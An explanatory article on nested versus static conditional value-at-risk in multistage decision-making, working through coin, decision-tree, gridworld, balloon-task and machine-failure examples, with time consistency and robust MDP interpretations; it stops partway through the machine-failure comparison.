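# Nested conditional value-at-risk: why it can be so cautious and why its value is hard to interpret

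## What conditional value-at-risk measures, once and stage by stage

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. It comes from finance and is now also used in insurance, energy planning, machine learning and robotics, wherever an average over all outcomes would hide a rare disaster. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, conditional tail expectation or expected tail loss.

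Many decisions in these fields are made in stages. A reservoir operator releases water month by month, and an insurer carries a policy for decades. A planner can use CVaR for such decisions in two ways. The first applies it once, at the start, to the total loss over all stages. The second, nested CVaR, works backward from the end, applying CVaR at every stage to the risk value of the following stage. Nested CVaR keeps the planner's rankings consistent as time passes, but it can produce much larger figures than applying CVaR once, and those figures are hard to interpret.

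### The worst share of a single loss

Let Z be an uncertain loss, and let ε be the tail share, the fraction of worst outcomes that the planner focuses on. Value-at-risk (VaR) at tail share ε is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. If a portfolio has a VaR of 10 million at ε = 0.05, it loses more than 10 million at most one time in twenty.

VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, make this their main criticism of VaR, which regulators had by then written into industry rules. Two positions can have the same VaR even though one loses a little more than that threshold and the other loses a ruinous amount. CVaR averages the losses beyond the threshold. When losses vary continuously, CVaR is the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR, and "the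 average of the worst 5 per cent" is then an exact description.

With a finite list of outcomes there is a complication, because the edge of the worst 5 per cent may fall inside a single outcome. Order the possible losses z₁ < z₂ < … < zₖ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, and let m be the first position at which the running total p₁ + … + pₘ reaches 1 − ε. VaR is then zₘ, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with their confidence level α rewritten as 1 − ε, is

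CVaR[Z] = (1/ε) × [ (p₁ + … + pₘ − (1 − ε)) × zₘ + pₘ₊₁zₘ₊₁ + … + pₖzₖ ].

The term in round brackets is the part of outcome m that belongs to the tail. For example, a loss might be 100 with probability 0.02, 10 with probability 0.08 and zero otherwise, with ε = 0.05. The worst 5 per cent then includes the full 2 per cent chance of losing 100 and 3 percentage points of the 8 per cent chance of losing 10, so CVaR is (0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 100)/0.05 = 46. Averaging all losses of 10 or more would use a 10 per cent tail and give 28, while averaging only losses above 10 would use a 2 per cent tail and give 100. Counting only part of the probability of losing 10 keeps the tail at exactly 5 per cent.

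If the loss of 100 becomes a loss of 1,000, VaR stays at 10 while CVaR rises from 46 to 406. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small probability, placed on a large enough loss, can move CVaR by any amount. They note that some writers see this sensitivity as an advantage, since a measure of catastrophic risk should respond to catastrophes. But it also makes CVaR depend heavily on how well the far tail is known.

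Rockafellar and Uryasev also give an equivalent formula that made CVaR practical to optimise:

CVaR[Z] = min over c of { c + (1/ε) × E[max(Z − c, 0)] }.

One can read c as a reserve set aside in advance, with each unit of loss beyond it counted 1/ε times. VaR is always one of the best reserves. In the example, c = 10 gives 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 90 = 46 again. The expression in braces is convex in c, so a computer can search for the best decision and the best reserve together, often by linear programming.

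Two more facts about CVaR matter once there are several stages. The first is that CVaR is coherent, which means it has four properties: a loss that is larger in every case never has a lower risk value; adding a sure amount to a loss adds that amount to its risk value; doubling a loss doubles its risk value; and pooling two losses never gives a risk value greater than the sum of their separate values. VaR can violate the last of these. The second is that ε controls how heavily CVaR weights the worst losses. At ε = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as ε shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest possible loss. With finitely many outcomes, it equals the largest loss when ε is no greater than the probability of that loss.

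### Two ways to use it over several stages

Suppose that losses L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ fall due over n stages. Static CVaR adds them up and applies the measure once:

static value = CVaR[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ].

Nested CVaR starts at the end. Set Rₙ₊₁ = 0 and then, for t = n, n − 1, …, 1, compute

Rₜ = CVaR[Lₜ + Rₜ₊₁ | what is known just before stage t].

The last number, R₁, is the nested value. Each Rₜ is uncertain when seen from earlier stages because it depends on what has happened by stage t, so the next CVaR can be applied to it. After its first step, the recursion therefore takes risk values as inputs, and the distribution of total losses no longer appears in it.

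The two methods can give different values even for a loss that depends on just two fair coins, tossed one after the other. Suppose the loss is 8 if both coins show tails and 0 otherwise, and the tail share is ε = 1/2. Only one of the four equally likely sequences produces a loss, so the mean loss is 8 × 1/4 = 2.

Static CVaR here is the average loss over the worst half of the four sequences. That half contains the double tails, with loss 8, and an equal weight of sequences with loss 0, so the average is 4. Anyone could check this by experiment. In a thousand repetitions, about 250 would have a loss of 8, and the worst 500 would average about 4.

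Nested CVaR is calculated backward, starting after the first toss. If the first coin showed heads, no loss can follow and the risk value is 0. If it showed tails, the second coin brings a loss of 8 or 0 with equal probability. The worst half of those outcomes is the loss of 8, so the risk value is 8. Before the first toss, the risk value at the next stage is therefore equally likely to be 8 or 0. The worst half is again 8, so the nested CVaR is 8.

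| Measure for the two coins | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2 |
| Static CVaR, ε = 1/2 | 4 |
| Nested CVaR, ε = 1/2 at each toss | 8 |
| Static CVaR, ε = 1/4 | 8 |

So nested CVaR with a tail share of 1/2 at each stage gives the same value here as static CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes (1/2 × 1/2), which is also the single worst outcome. With a third coin, and a loss only if all three show tails, nested CVaR would still equal the full loss, and static CVaR would need a tail share of 1/8 to match it.

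This happens because each toss has only two equally likely results. At ε = 1/2, the worst half is just the worse result, so CVaR becomes a maximum at each stage, and the nested calculation takes the maximum of these maxima. Rockafellar and Uryasev remarked in 2002 that CVaR can easily become a maximum in scenario trees, the branching diagrams planners use to represent uncertainty, since an early stage may have only a few branches. Some of the caution in a nested calculation may therefore come from how coarsely the tree is drawn.

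### Why anyone would nest: time consistency

The case for the recursion rests on time consistency, which requires that if one prospect has at least as high a risk value as another in every possible state tomorrow, it also has at least as high a risk value today. Riedel (2004), in *Dynamic coherent risk measures*, used an equality version, in which two positions with the same risk in every possible state tomorrow, and no payments due before then, should have the same risk now. Yu and Shen (2024), in *On the Value of Risk-Averse Multistage Stochastic Programming in Capacity Planning*, use Ruszczyński's 2010 version for streams of costs, which applies only when the two streams have the same costs up to the later date.

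Static CVaR violates the requirement in the two-coin example. Compare the original gamble with a second prospect that costs 7 whenever the first coin shows tails, whatever the second coin does. After heads, both have a risk value of 0. After tails, the gamble has a risk value of 8 and the alternative 7, so the gamble is at least as risky in every state tomorrow. Yet today static CVaR at ε = 1/2 gives 4 for the gamble and 7 for the alternative, which reverses the order. Nested CVaR gives 8 and 7, which preserves it. A planner who follows static CVaR can therefore make plans that she will later abandon.

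Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, interpret a policy as time consistent if and only if the planner will actually carry out the decisions it lays down for the future. Planners can also ensure this by binding themselves to a plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a study of human choice in a two-stage task, distinguishes fixed, precommitted and nested procedures. Under the fixed procedure, the chooser applies CVaR afresh at each stage, with the same ε, to all the losses still to come, which leads to inconsistency. Under precommitment, the chooser assesses risk only from the start and then holds to the resulting plan. This is static CVaR with no later revision, and it is a coherent position for anyone who can make the commitment stick and has a reason to privilege the starting point. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in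 Choice* (2021) counts both precommitted and nested CVaR as time consistent in the sense that matters for long-run planning, which is that one's future self will voluntarily do what one now intends.

For a planner who does want to reassess at every stage, the requirement leads to a recursion by a short argument. Suppose that a measure assigns each prospect X a risk value ρₜ₊₁(X) in every state tomorrow, and that the risk value of a sure amount is that amount. Now replace X, in each state, by the sure amount ρₜ₊₁(X). Tomorrow the original and its replacement have equal risk values everywhere. Time consistency, applied in both directions, makes them equal today as well:

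ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X)).

The right-hand side involves only the uncertainty that resolves between today and tomorrow, so it is a one-stage measure of tomorrow's risk values. Repeating this step for ρₜ₊₁ and each later measure breaks the assessment into a chain of one-stage measures. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call this theorem a central result of the field.

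*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2017) reduces the argument to its essentials and shows that earlier assessments can be written as a function of later ones exactly when the two are consistent. Its counterexample for static CVaR uses four equally likely outcomes, and the planner learns tomorrow whether the result lies in the first pair or the second. The first prospect has losses 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the second has losses 1, 3, 2 and 2. At ε = 1/2, tomorrow's CVaR for both prospects is 3 in the first pair and 2 in the second, but today's static CVaR is 3 for the first prospect and 2.5 for the second. No rule could compute today's static CVaR from tomorrow's values, because the same values, 3 and 2, would have to give two different answers.

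What the recursion buys is backward planning. In a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action fix the odds of the next state, let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s. The planner then computes, from the last stage to the first,

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + CVaR[Vₜ₊₁(next state) | s, a] }.

Each step needs only the values from the step after it, exactly as when one minimises expected cost. For static CVaR, as the course notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* explain, the state must also carry the total cost incurred so far, which can enlarge the problem a great deal. (Those notes reserve "time consistent" for a measure whose static and nested values always coincide. That is a far stronger demand. Shapiro and Li report that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, just the mean and the maximum meet it.)

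The guarantee can fail when several plans are optimal. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) constructs a tree with two equally likely branches, one cheap and one expensive, and a final choice of a quantity between 1 and 2. Each unit costs 1 on the cheap branch and 4 on the expensive one. With ε below 1/2, nested CVaR equals the worst case, so the best attainable value is 4, and it remains 4 even if the plan wastefully buys two units on the cheap branch. That plan is therefore optimal from the start but no longer optimal once the cheap branch is reached. This happens because CVaR puts no weight on improvements outside the tail. Solving the recursion backward and minimising at every state avoids such plans, and the problem does not arise when the optimal plan is unique.

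Time consistency does not by itself require so much caution. The theorem requires a chain of one-stage measures, but they need not all be CVaR at the same ε. For the two coins, a planner could take the mean over one toss and CVaR at ε = 1/2 over the other. This gives 4 in either order, the same as static CVaR, and both versions are time consistent. The value jumps to 8 when the planner takes the tail average over both tosses. Iancu and colleagues show that replacing one of the links by a mean in this way never gives more than the static value.

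### Two complaints

Iancu and colleagues heard from managers that nested measures seemed "overly conservative", since the risks compound over time when an extreme quantile is taken of something that is already an extreme quantile. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* says only that nested CVaR "sometimes" becomes much more conservative. That qualification is necessary, as a variant of the two-coin example shows. The loss of 8 now occurs unless both coins show heads, and ε = 3/4. Three of the four sequences give a loss of 8, so static CVaR is 8. In the nested calculation, the risk value is 8 after tails on the first toss, because the loss is then certain, and (1/2 × 8 + 1/4 × 0)/(3/4), or about 5.3, after heads. The nested value at the start is about 7.1, which is lower than the static value. This agrees with Iancu and colleagues' general finding that applying a measure repeatedly need not give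 a higher assessed risk than applying it once. Whether nested CVaR is too conservative, as the managers thought, therefore depends on the loss and the tree.

The other complaint, which Iancu and colleagues make themselves, is that the result has no plain meaning. A static value of 4 means that the average loss in the worst half of cases is 4, which a board or a regulator can understand and test. The nested value of 8 is the average over the worst half of a set of numbers, each of which is an average over the worst half of what might follow. One can try to interpret it by finding the equivalent tail share, the share at which static CVaR gives the same figure (the largest such share, if there are several). With ε = 1/2 at each toss, the equivalent share is 1/4 for a loss that requires two tails. If the loss of 8 depends on the second coin alone, the same ε still gives a nested value of 8, but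 static CVaR at 1/2 is also 8, so the equivalent share is 1/2. One therefore can't work out the equivalent share from the tail share used at each stage without knowing the loss.

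## A decision tree and a gridworld where a remote loss decides the choice

With the two coins, the planner only had to put a value on a loss. When she also has a choice to make, static and nested CVaR can lead her to choose differently. *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, by Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan, shows how in two small problems. Their shorter paper of the same year, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, takes the comparison further. Both papers count rewards instead of losses, so a lower figure is worse, and CVaR is the average over the lowest share ε of rewards.

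### Three agents and one decision

Gagne and Dayan compare three agents. The committed agent sticks to the plan that had the best static CVaR at the start, the fixed agent reapplies CVaR at every decision, and the nested agent uses nested CVaR.

In the decision tree, ε is 0.1 and the agent may have to choose between a safe option and a gamble. At the start, the static CVaR is 0 for the plan to play safe and 0.7 for the plan to gamble. At the decision, the values are 0 and −2. The following odds give these values. With probability 0.9, the agent receives 2 and has nothing to decide. With probability 0.1, it must choose between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

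Viewed from the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is the branch that contains the decision. Static CVaR averages over all outcomes in that branch, which gives 0 for the safe option and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 for the gamble. The committed agent therefore plans to gamble, and does so if it reaches the decision.

The fixed agent has the same preference at the start, but when it reaches the decision, it judges each option by the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible. For the gamble, that worst tenth consists only of the −2. The agent therefore takes the sure reward and abandons the plan it had preferred, even though the plan was made for exactly this situation.

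Such a reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose an outsider offers at the start to bind the fixed agent to the gamble for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 is better than 0. If the decision then comes, the outsider offers to release the agent for 1.5, and it accepts because −1.5 is better than −2. It has now paid 2 in total and would have had 0 if it had declined both offers.

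The nested agent can't be exploited in this way. At the decision, it values the gamble at −2 and the safe option at 0. It carries these values back to the start unchanged, because the branch with the decision fills the worst tenth of outcomes there. It therefore plans to take the safe option and later does so, giving up a gamble worth 0.7 on average.

### Carrying −5 back to the start

Gagne and Dayan then add a remote branch that ends in a reward of −5. The branch has a probability of 0.001 from the later decision and 0.0001 from the start. The nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

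Suppose the gamble's bad result, which has probability 0.1, no longer pays −2 at once but leads to a second chance move. This move pays −2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a third, which pays −2 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. An agent that gambles receives −5 only if the unlikely result occurs at all three moves, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The nested agent works backward from the last move. There, the −5 has probability 0.1, so it makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes and the risk value is −5. One move earlier, there is a 0.1 chance of reaching a position with risk value −5, which again makes up the whole worst tenth. The same happens at the decision and at the start. The risk value at the start is therefore still −5, which is worse than a sure −4.

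Lowering the outcome from −2 to −5 barely changes the gamble's static CVaR. An outcome with probability 0.0001 can make up at most 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth, of the worst tenth, so the static value falls by 3 × 0.001 = 0.003, from 0.7 to 0.697.

| Value at ε = 0.1 | Original safe option | Original gamble | Sure loss of 4 | Gamble with remote branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR from the start (committed agent) | 0 | 0.7 | −4 | 0.697 |
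| CVaR at the decision (fixed agent) | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2.03 |
| Nested CVaR, at the decision or the start | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 |

Of the three agents, only the nested one pays. In effect, it multiplies the probability of the bad branch by 10 at each of four stages, which turns 0.0001 into 1, while static CVaR can multiply it by 10 only once. Over n stages, the nested factor can reach 1/εⁿ. A longer chain of moves, each with a 0.1 chance of going wrong, would make the −5 rarer without changing the nested value.

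The result depends on the probabilities at each move matching the tail share. If the last move led to −5 with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, its risk value would be −3.5, the average of −5 and −2, and the nested agent would not accept a loss of 4.

The payment is defensible, because any agent that began at the last move with ε = 0.1 would pay 4 to escape it, whichever of the three rules it followed. The nested agent makes that choice in advance. But suppose it could take the gamble now and pay the 4 only if it reached the last move, which happens one time in a hundred. Waiting would have a nested value of −4, because the −4 fills the worst tenth at every earlier stage, just as the −5 did. Paying at once has the same value, so the agent is indifferent between the two, although waiting has an average reward of 0.68. Shapiro and Ugurlu found this weakness in nested plans, which can be optimal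 from the start and still waste money on branches outside the tail. The weakness is harder to excuse than the caution, and a planner could remove it by choosing the plan with the best mean whenever nested values tie.

A chain of favourable bets can produce the same effect without any remote disaster. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, an agent passes through four states, each of which pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR of one such bet is 1 − 0.2/ε for ε ≥ 0.1, and it is negative whenever ε is below 0.2. Nested CVaR adds these values, so at ε = 0.1 it values the four bets at −4, the result of losing all of them, which has probability 0.0001. Their static CVaR is about +0.88, because the agent seldom loses several of the four independent bets.

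Gagne and Dayan attribute the difference to the fact that the nested agent ignores the luck it has already had. At each state it prepares for the worst tenth of what comes next, even if earlier bets have already produced a very unlikely run of losses. They suggest that some people may likewise be extremely risk-averse because they divide a problem into many steps and judge each one unfavourably. In that case, they predict, encouraging these people to consider the whole range of final results should make them bolder.

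### Slipping towards the lava

The second problem in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent starts in the upper left corner and can go left or right. A goal worth +3 is at the right end of the board, and an exit labelled "Quit", worth −2, is at the left end. A lava pit worth −15 lies below. A move can fail and drop the agent downward, with probability 0.08 when it tries to go right and 0.04 when it tries to go left. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the exit or the pit. The problem uses an ε of 0.18.

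The first case is a square directly above lava, with the goal one move to the right and the exit one move to the left. Going right has a mean reward of 0.92 × 3 + 0.08 × (−15) = 1.56, compared with −2.52 for going left, so an agent maximising the mean would go right. The worst 18 per cent of outcomes from going right consist of 8 percentage points at −15 and 10 at +3, which average −5. For going left, they consist of 4 points at −15 and 14 at −2, which average about −4.9, so CVaR at 0.18 is slightly better for the exit.

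If the three agents started on this square, with only one move left, they would agree about it. They differ over squares higher up, where reaching the lava takes more than one slip. CVaR multiplies an outcome's probability by at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6. Static CVaR applies that factor once to the whole series of slips, while nested CVaR can apply it to every slip.

| Slips needed, all on rightward moves | Actual probability | Largest weight in static CVaR | Largest weight in nested CVaR |
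|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.0064 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

At ε = 0.18, the nested agent heads for the exit from the start. The committed agent heads for the goal and keeps moving right even after slips have brought it close to the lava. The fixed agent also sets out for the goal, but it turns back towards the exit if it slips too close to the lava. Gagne and Dayan ran 20,000 simulated episodes for each agent and found that each agent always took the same action in a given square, whatever the time.

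The disagreement disappears at the extremes. At ε = 1 every CVaR is a mean, so all three rules maximise the average reward and go right. As ε approaches 0 they all look only at the worst outcome, and in the gridworld they all go left to quit. (In the single square above, an ε of 0.04 or less gives both moves a value of −15, since both can end in the lava, and CVaR no longer provides a reason to choose either.)

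Gagne and Dayan also looked between the extremes for the value of ε at which each agent switches from quitting to heading for the goal, using three squares at different distances from the lava pit. The committed agent switched at the lowest ε in all three. In the two squares further from the lava, the nested agent needed the highest ε, as expected from the table. But next to the lava, it switched at a lower ε than the fixed agent.

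A likely reason is that any single slip is fatal next to the pit, whereas farther away several slips must all occur. Take two rightward moves in a row directly above lava. The chance of falling in is 1 − 0.92² = 0.154, and CVaR over the whole trip gives this outcome a weight of 0.154/0.18, or 0.85. Nested CVaR raises the chance of a slip on each move from 0.08 to 0.44, so the chance of surviving both is 0.56 × 0.56 and the weight of the lava is only 0.69. Nesting therefore exaggerates a remote danger more than an immediate one, and when the danger is immediate it can be less cautious than CVaR over the whole trip.

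The committed agent's switching points are less certain than the other results. To find its policy, Gagne and Dayan adapted an algorithm that Chow and colleagues published in 2015, and they interpolated between 21 values of ε. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) report that Hau and colleagues later found problems in which the original algorithm returns a suboptimal plan. Godbout and Durand attribute this failure to the algorithm overestimating the static CVaR of some plans, and they construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every starting ε. These findings don't prove that the gridworld policy is wrong, and they don't affect the decision tree, whose two plans can be compared by hand.

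### Bolder after bad luck

Chow's method also shows how the committed agent's caution changes along the way. To keep to its original plan, the agent must know which part of its present prospects belongs to the tail it chose at the start. It therefore carries a running tail share and updates it after every chance event:

new ε = old ε × (probability reweighting of the event that occurred).

In the decision tree, the agent starts with ε = 0.1. The bad branch has probability 0.1 and lies entirely in the tail, so its reweighting is 10 and the new ε is 1. The committed agent is then risk-neutral, so it takes the gamble for its average reward of 0.7 and gives the possible −2 no extra weight.

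This is correct by the agent's own standard, because it set out to get the best average over the worst tenth of cases and is now in that tenth. But it is an odd form of caution for anyone who fears disaster, because the agent stops being careful just when its position has become bad. The agent also acts differently in identical positions depending on how it reached them. An agent that started at the decision with ε = 0.1 would refuse the gamble.

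Good luck has the opposite effect. In the second gridworld, from *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, lava lies along the bottom row between the start in the bottom left corner and the goal on the right. The nested agent goes straight to the top before crossing. The committed agent takes a riskier route at first and then, having survived, stays further from the lava near the end. Gagne and Dayan describe this as the inverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers bet more freely with their winnings. The fixed agent is less conservative than the nested one and does not become more careful towards the end.

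This suggests that the luck before a choice predicts which agent will be more cautious. In the decision tree, the agent chooses only after bad luck. By then the committed agent has become less cautious, while the nested agent still applies ε = 0.1. In a task where the agent chooses only after good luck, the committed agent should be the more cautious one.

Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, found such a reversal. In that task, a standard psychological test of attitudes to risk, a person pumps up a virtual balloon and earns a little with every pump. She can stop at any time and keep the money, but she loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. Sui et al. compared the two agents on a single balloon, assuming that the burst probability is the same for every pump and that the agent knows it. The committed agent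 planned fewer pumps than the nested agent at every ε below 1.

Suppose each pump earns 1 and bursts the balloon with probability 0.1, and let ε be 0.5. A plan of n pumps succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ, so its static CVaR is n × [1 − (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.5] as long as that is positive. The committed agent's best plan is therefore three pumps, with a value of 1.37. The nested agent doubles the burst probability to 0.2 at every pump and values the plan at n × 0.8ⁿ, which is highest at four or five pumps, with a value of 1.64. The plans differ because the committed agent's running ε changes. It falls from 0.5 to 0.44 after one successful pump and to 0.38 after two, because each burst the agent avoided was part of the tail. As Sui and colleagues point out, an agent that is still pumping can only have had good luck, so the committed agent's ε never rises.

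### Resolute, naive and consistent choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with preferences that change over time. A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it even when she would no longer choose it. A naive chooser follows whatever plan looks best at the moment, without realizing that she may abandon it later. A consistent chooser adopts only plans she will still want to carry out when the time comes.

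The committed, or resolute, agent gets the best static CVaR available, provided that something holds it to the plan, as a contract may do for an insurer. In the tree, a committed person who reaches the gamble has to take it, even though they would decline it if they reassessed it at ε = 0.1.

In the tree, the fixed agent is naive. It prefers one plan but follows another, and the outsider's two offers show what it can lose as a result. The gridworld version is more sophisticated, because it also works backward and accounts for the choices its later selves will make. When it sets out for the goal, it has already allowed for turning back after a slip. The conflict remains, because by the static CVaR it uses at the start, it would do at least as well to bind its later selves to the best static plan.

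The fixed rule is easy to adopt by accident. It arose in distributional reinforcement learning, where a program learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of their mean, and applying CVaR at each choice is the obvious next step. Lim and Malik show in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the field's standard way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

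The nested agent is consistent, and it needs no contract or memory of its past luck. This is the strongest argument for nesting when an agent will reassess its position at every stage anyway and regards each stage's worst cases as equally serious. In the remote branch, however, the agent pays 4 to avoid a result that occurs once in a thousand gambles, which lowers the average reward at the decision by about 4.7 compared with taking the gamble.

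### What choices can reveal

Gagne and Dayan were interested in behaviour, and they found substantial risk aversion when they reanalysed the choices of many people in the two-step task, a widely used laboratory test of planning. In a model that ignored risk, some of that aversion had appeared as slow learning or as a habit of repeating earlier choices. But the task can't show which of the three agents people resemble, because it wasn't designed to measure attitudes to risk. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review of work on animals and machines, describes only the committed and nested forms of CVaR for sequences of choices.

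Nested CVaR is particularly hard to identify from behaviour. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* considers a reward of 1 that an agent receives only if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of death. At ε = 0.1, the nested agent gives death a weight of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 at each step, so the reward is worth 0.5 from one step away, 0.25 from two and 0.125 from three. A risk-neutral agent would assign the same values if it believed the chance of death at each step was 50 per cent. A nested agent facing a constant hazard h behaves like a risk-neutral agent that believes the hazard is h/ε, as long as ε is larger than h.

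An observer who sees only the choices may therefore be unable to tell great caution from a pessimistic belief. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* met this problem when fitting nested CVaR to the behaviour of mice near a possible threat. Either a low ε or a pessimistic starting belief about the danger made the simulated mice keep their approaches short and cautious. Nested CVaR also gives extra weight to chance events whose odds the animal knows, whereas a pessimistic belief affects only the odds it is unsure of. This difference could in principle separate the two explanations, but the data were not enough to do so.

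## Two machines that can fail, read as a game against altered probabilities

Every CVaR equals an ordinary average under altered probabilities, with a limit on how much the probabilities can be altered. Great caution can therefore lead to the same choices as a pessimistic belief.

### CVaR as a worst-case average

Imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the outcomes and wants the average loss to be as large as possible. The adversary multiplies each probability pᵢ by a factor ξᵢ. No factor may be negative or exceed 1/ε, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the largest average loss the adversary can reach:

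CVaR[Z] = max over ξ of Σ pᵢξᵢzᵢ, where 0 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1/ε and Σ pᵢξᵢ = 1.

The adversary does best by raising the probability of the worst outcome as far as the limit allows, then moving to the next worst. Suppose again that the loss is 100 with probability 0.02, 10 with probability 0.08 and otherwise zero, with ε = 0.05. The adversary can then multiply a probability by at most 20, so it raises the probability of losing 100 from 0.02 to 0.4. It puts the remaining 0.6 on the loss of 10, multiplying that probability by 7.5, and leaves zero probability for no loss. The average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, the same CVaR as before. In general, outcomes entirely inside the worst 5 per cent get a factor of 20, those entirely outside get zero, and one that straddles the edge gets a factor in between.

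The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. CVaR therefore gives no protection against a disaster that the model leaves out, whatever the tail share.

Iancu and colleagues generalize this result. Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of permitted probabilities, and the measures differ only in their sets. One measure never exceeds another if and only if its set lies inside the other's. Comparing the sets therefore shows whether nesting always adds caution.

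### One limit per step or one per path

Nested CVaR applies the formula at every stage, so the adversary gets a new limit of 1/ε each time something uncertain happens. Over two stages, with outcomes x₁ and x₂, the calculation is

nested CVaR = max over ξ₁, ξ₂ of Σ p(x₁)ξ₁(x₁) × Σ p(x₂|x₁)ξ₂(x₂|x₁) × loss(x₁, x₂).

The factors multiply along each path, so their product can reach (1/ε)ᵀ over T uncertain steps, provided that each step's probabilities still add up to 1.

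For static CVaR, a whole path counts as a single outcome. The adversary can still change the probabilities step by step, but the product of the factors along any path may not exceed 1/ε:

ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_T ≤ 1/ε.

With the two coins and ε = 1/2, the nested adversary doubles the chance of tails on each coin, which raises the probability of double tails from 1/4 to 1 and gives a value of 8. The static adversary can double the probability of double tails only once, to 1/2, which gives a value of 4.

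The nested game has a counterpart in robust Markov decision processes, where a planner who does not fully trust the transition probabilities minimises her expected cost under the worst of a specified set of them. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), uses the set in which each next state's probability is at most 1/ε times the modelled one. He proves that this planner and one who uses nested CVaR have the same optimal action in every state, as long as the state and action determine the immediate cost. He presents this partly as a way to explain nested measures, whose recursive definition makes them hard to interpret. On this reading, a nested value is the highest expected loss under any model whose one-step probabilities are at most 1/ε times the original ones.

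Osogami's version for random costs is more cautious than the nested CVaR defined earlier. It applies CVaR separately to the immediate cost and to the risk value of the next state, so in the same step the adversary can alter the probabilities of each up to its own limit. Suppose that a repair costing 1 and a move to a state with risk value 1 each have probability 0.05, independently. At ε = 0.05, adding the two separate CVaRs gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a single CVaR over the sum gives 1.05 because the two events seldom coincide.

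Economists call a set of probability models rectangular if it has separate limits at each step. One can then take the probabilities for the next step from one model and those for later steps from others, choosing a different one for each state, and the result is always another model in the set. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) study a decision-maker who judges every option by the worst model in a set. They prove that her preferences are consistent over time if and only if the set is rectangular and she updates each model in it by Bayes' rule.

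In an example from Iancu and colleagues, a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, nobody knows which, and there is a loss of 100 if two tosses differ. Either bias gives an expected loss of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48. But after one toss the worst-case expected loss is 60 whatever the result, because the coin might favour the opposite side. A sure loss of 50 therefore looks worse than the gamble today but better after the first toss, whichever way it lands. Making the set of models rectangular requires adding one in which the coin favours tails after heads and heads after tails. This raises today's worst-case expected loss to 60 and removes the conflict, although no coin with a fixed bias behaves that way.

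Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) describe the static game similarly in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They call the limit on the product of the factors a budget that the adversary must split along the path, and prove that static CVaR is the worst expected cost within that budget. They contrast this with Osogami's result, where the worst can happen at every step.

In their formula each factor depends only on the previous state and the new one, but the equality does not hold in general unless the adversary also remembers earlier events. Suppose two fair coins are tossed in turn, each tail adds a cost of 1, the state no longer records the first result when the second coin is tossed, and ε = 3/4. Static CVaR is 4/3, the average cost over the three sequences with at least one tail. To reach it, the adversary has to rule out two heads while leaving heads possible on either toss,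 so the odds for the second toss must depend on the result of the first. An adversary without that memory can reach at most 7/6.

### Ten chances to fail, or three faults in a row

Two machines show how much the choice of limit matters. Machine A runs for ten steps, has a fault with probability 0.001 at each step, and fails at the first fault. Machine B runs for three steps, has a fault with probability 0.02 at each step, and fails only if it has a fault at all three. Faults are independent. The loss is 1 if the machine fails and 0 otherwise, so each risk value equals the probability of failure under the adversary's probabilities. The tail share is 0.05, which makes the limit 20.

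Machine A fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996, and static CVaR multiplies this by 20 to give 0.199. The nested adversary instead raises the chance of a fault from 0.001 to 0.02 at each step. If v is the risk value of the remaining steps, each backward step computes 0.02 + 0.98v, and ten steps give 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183.

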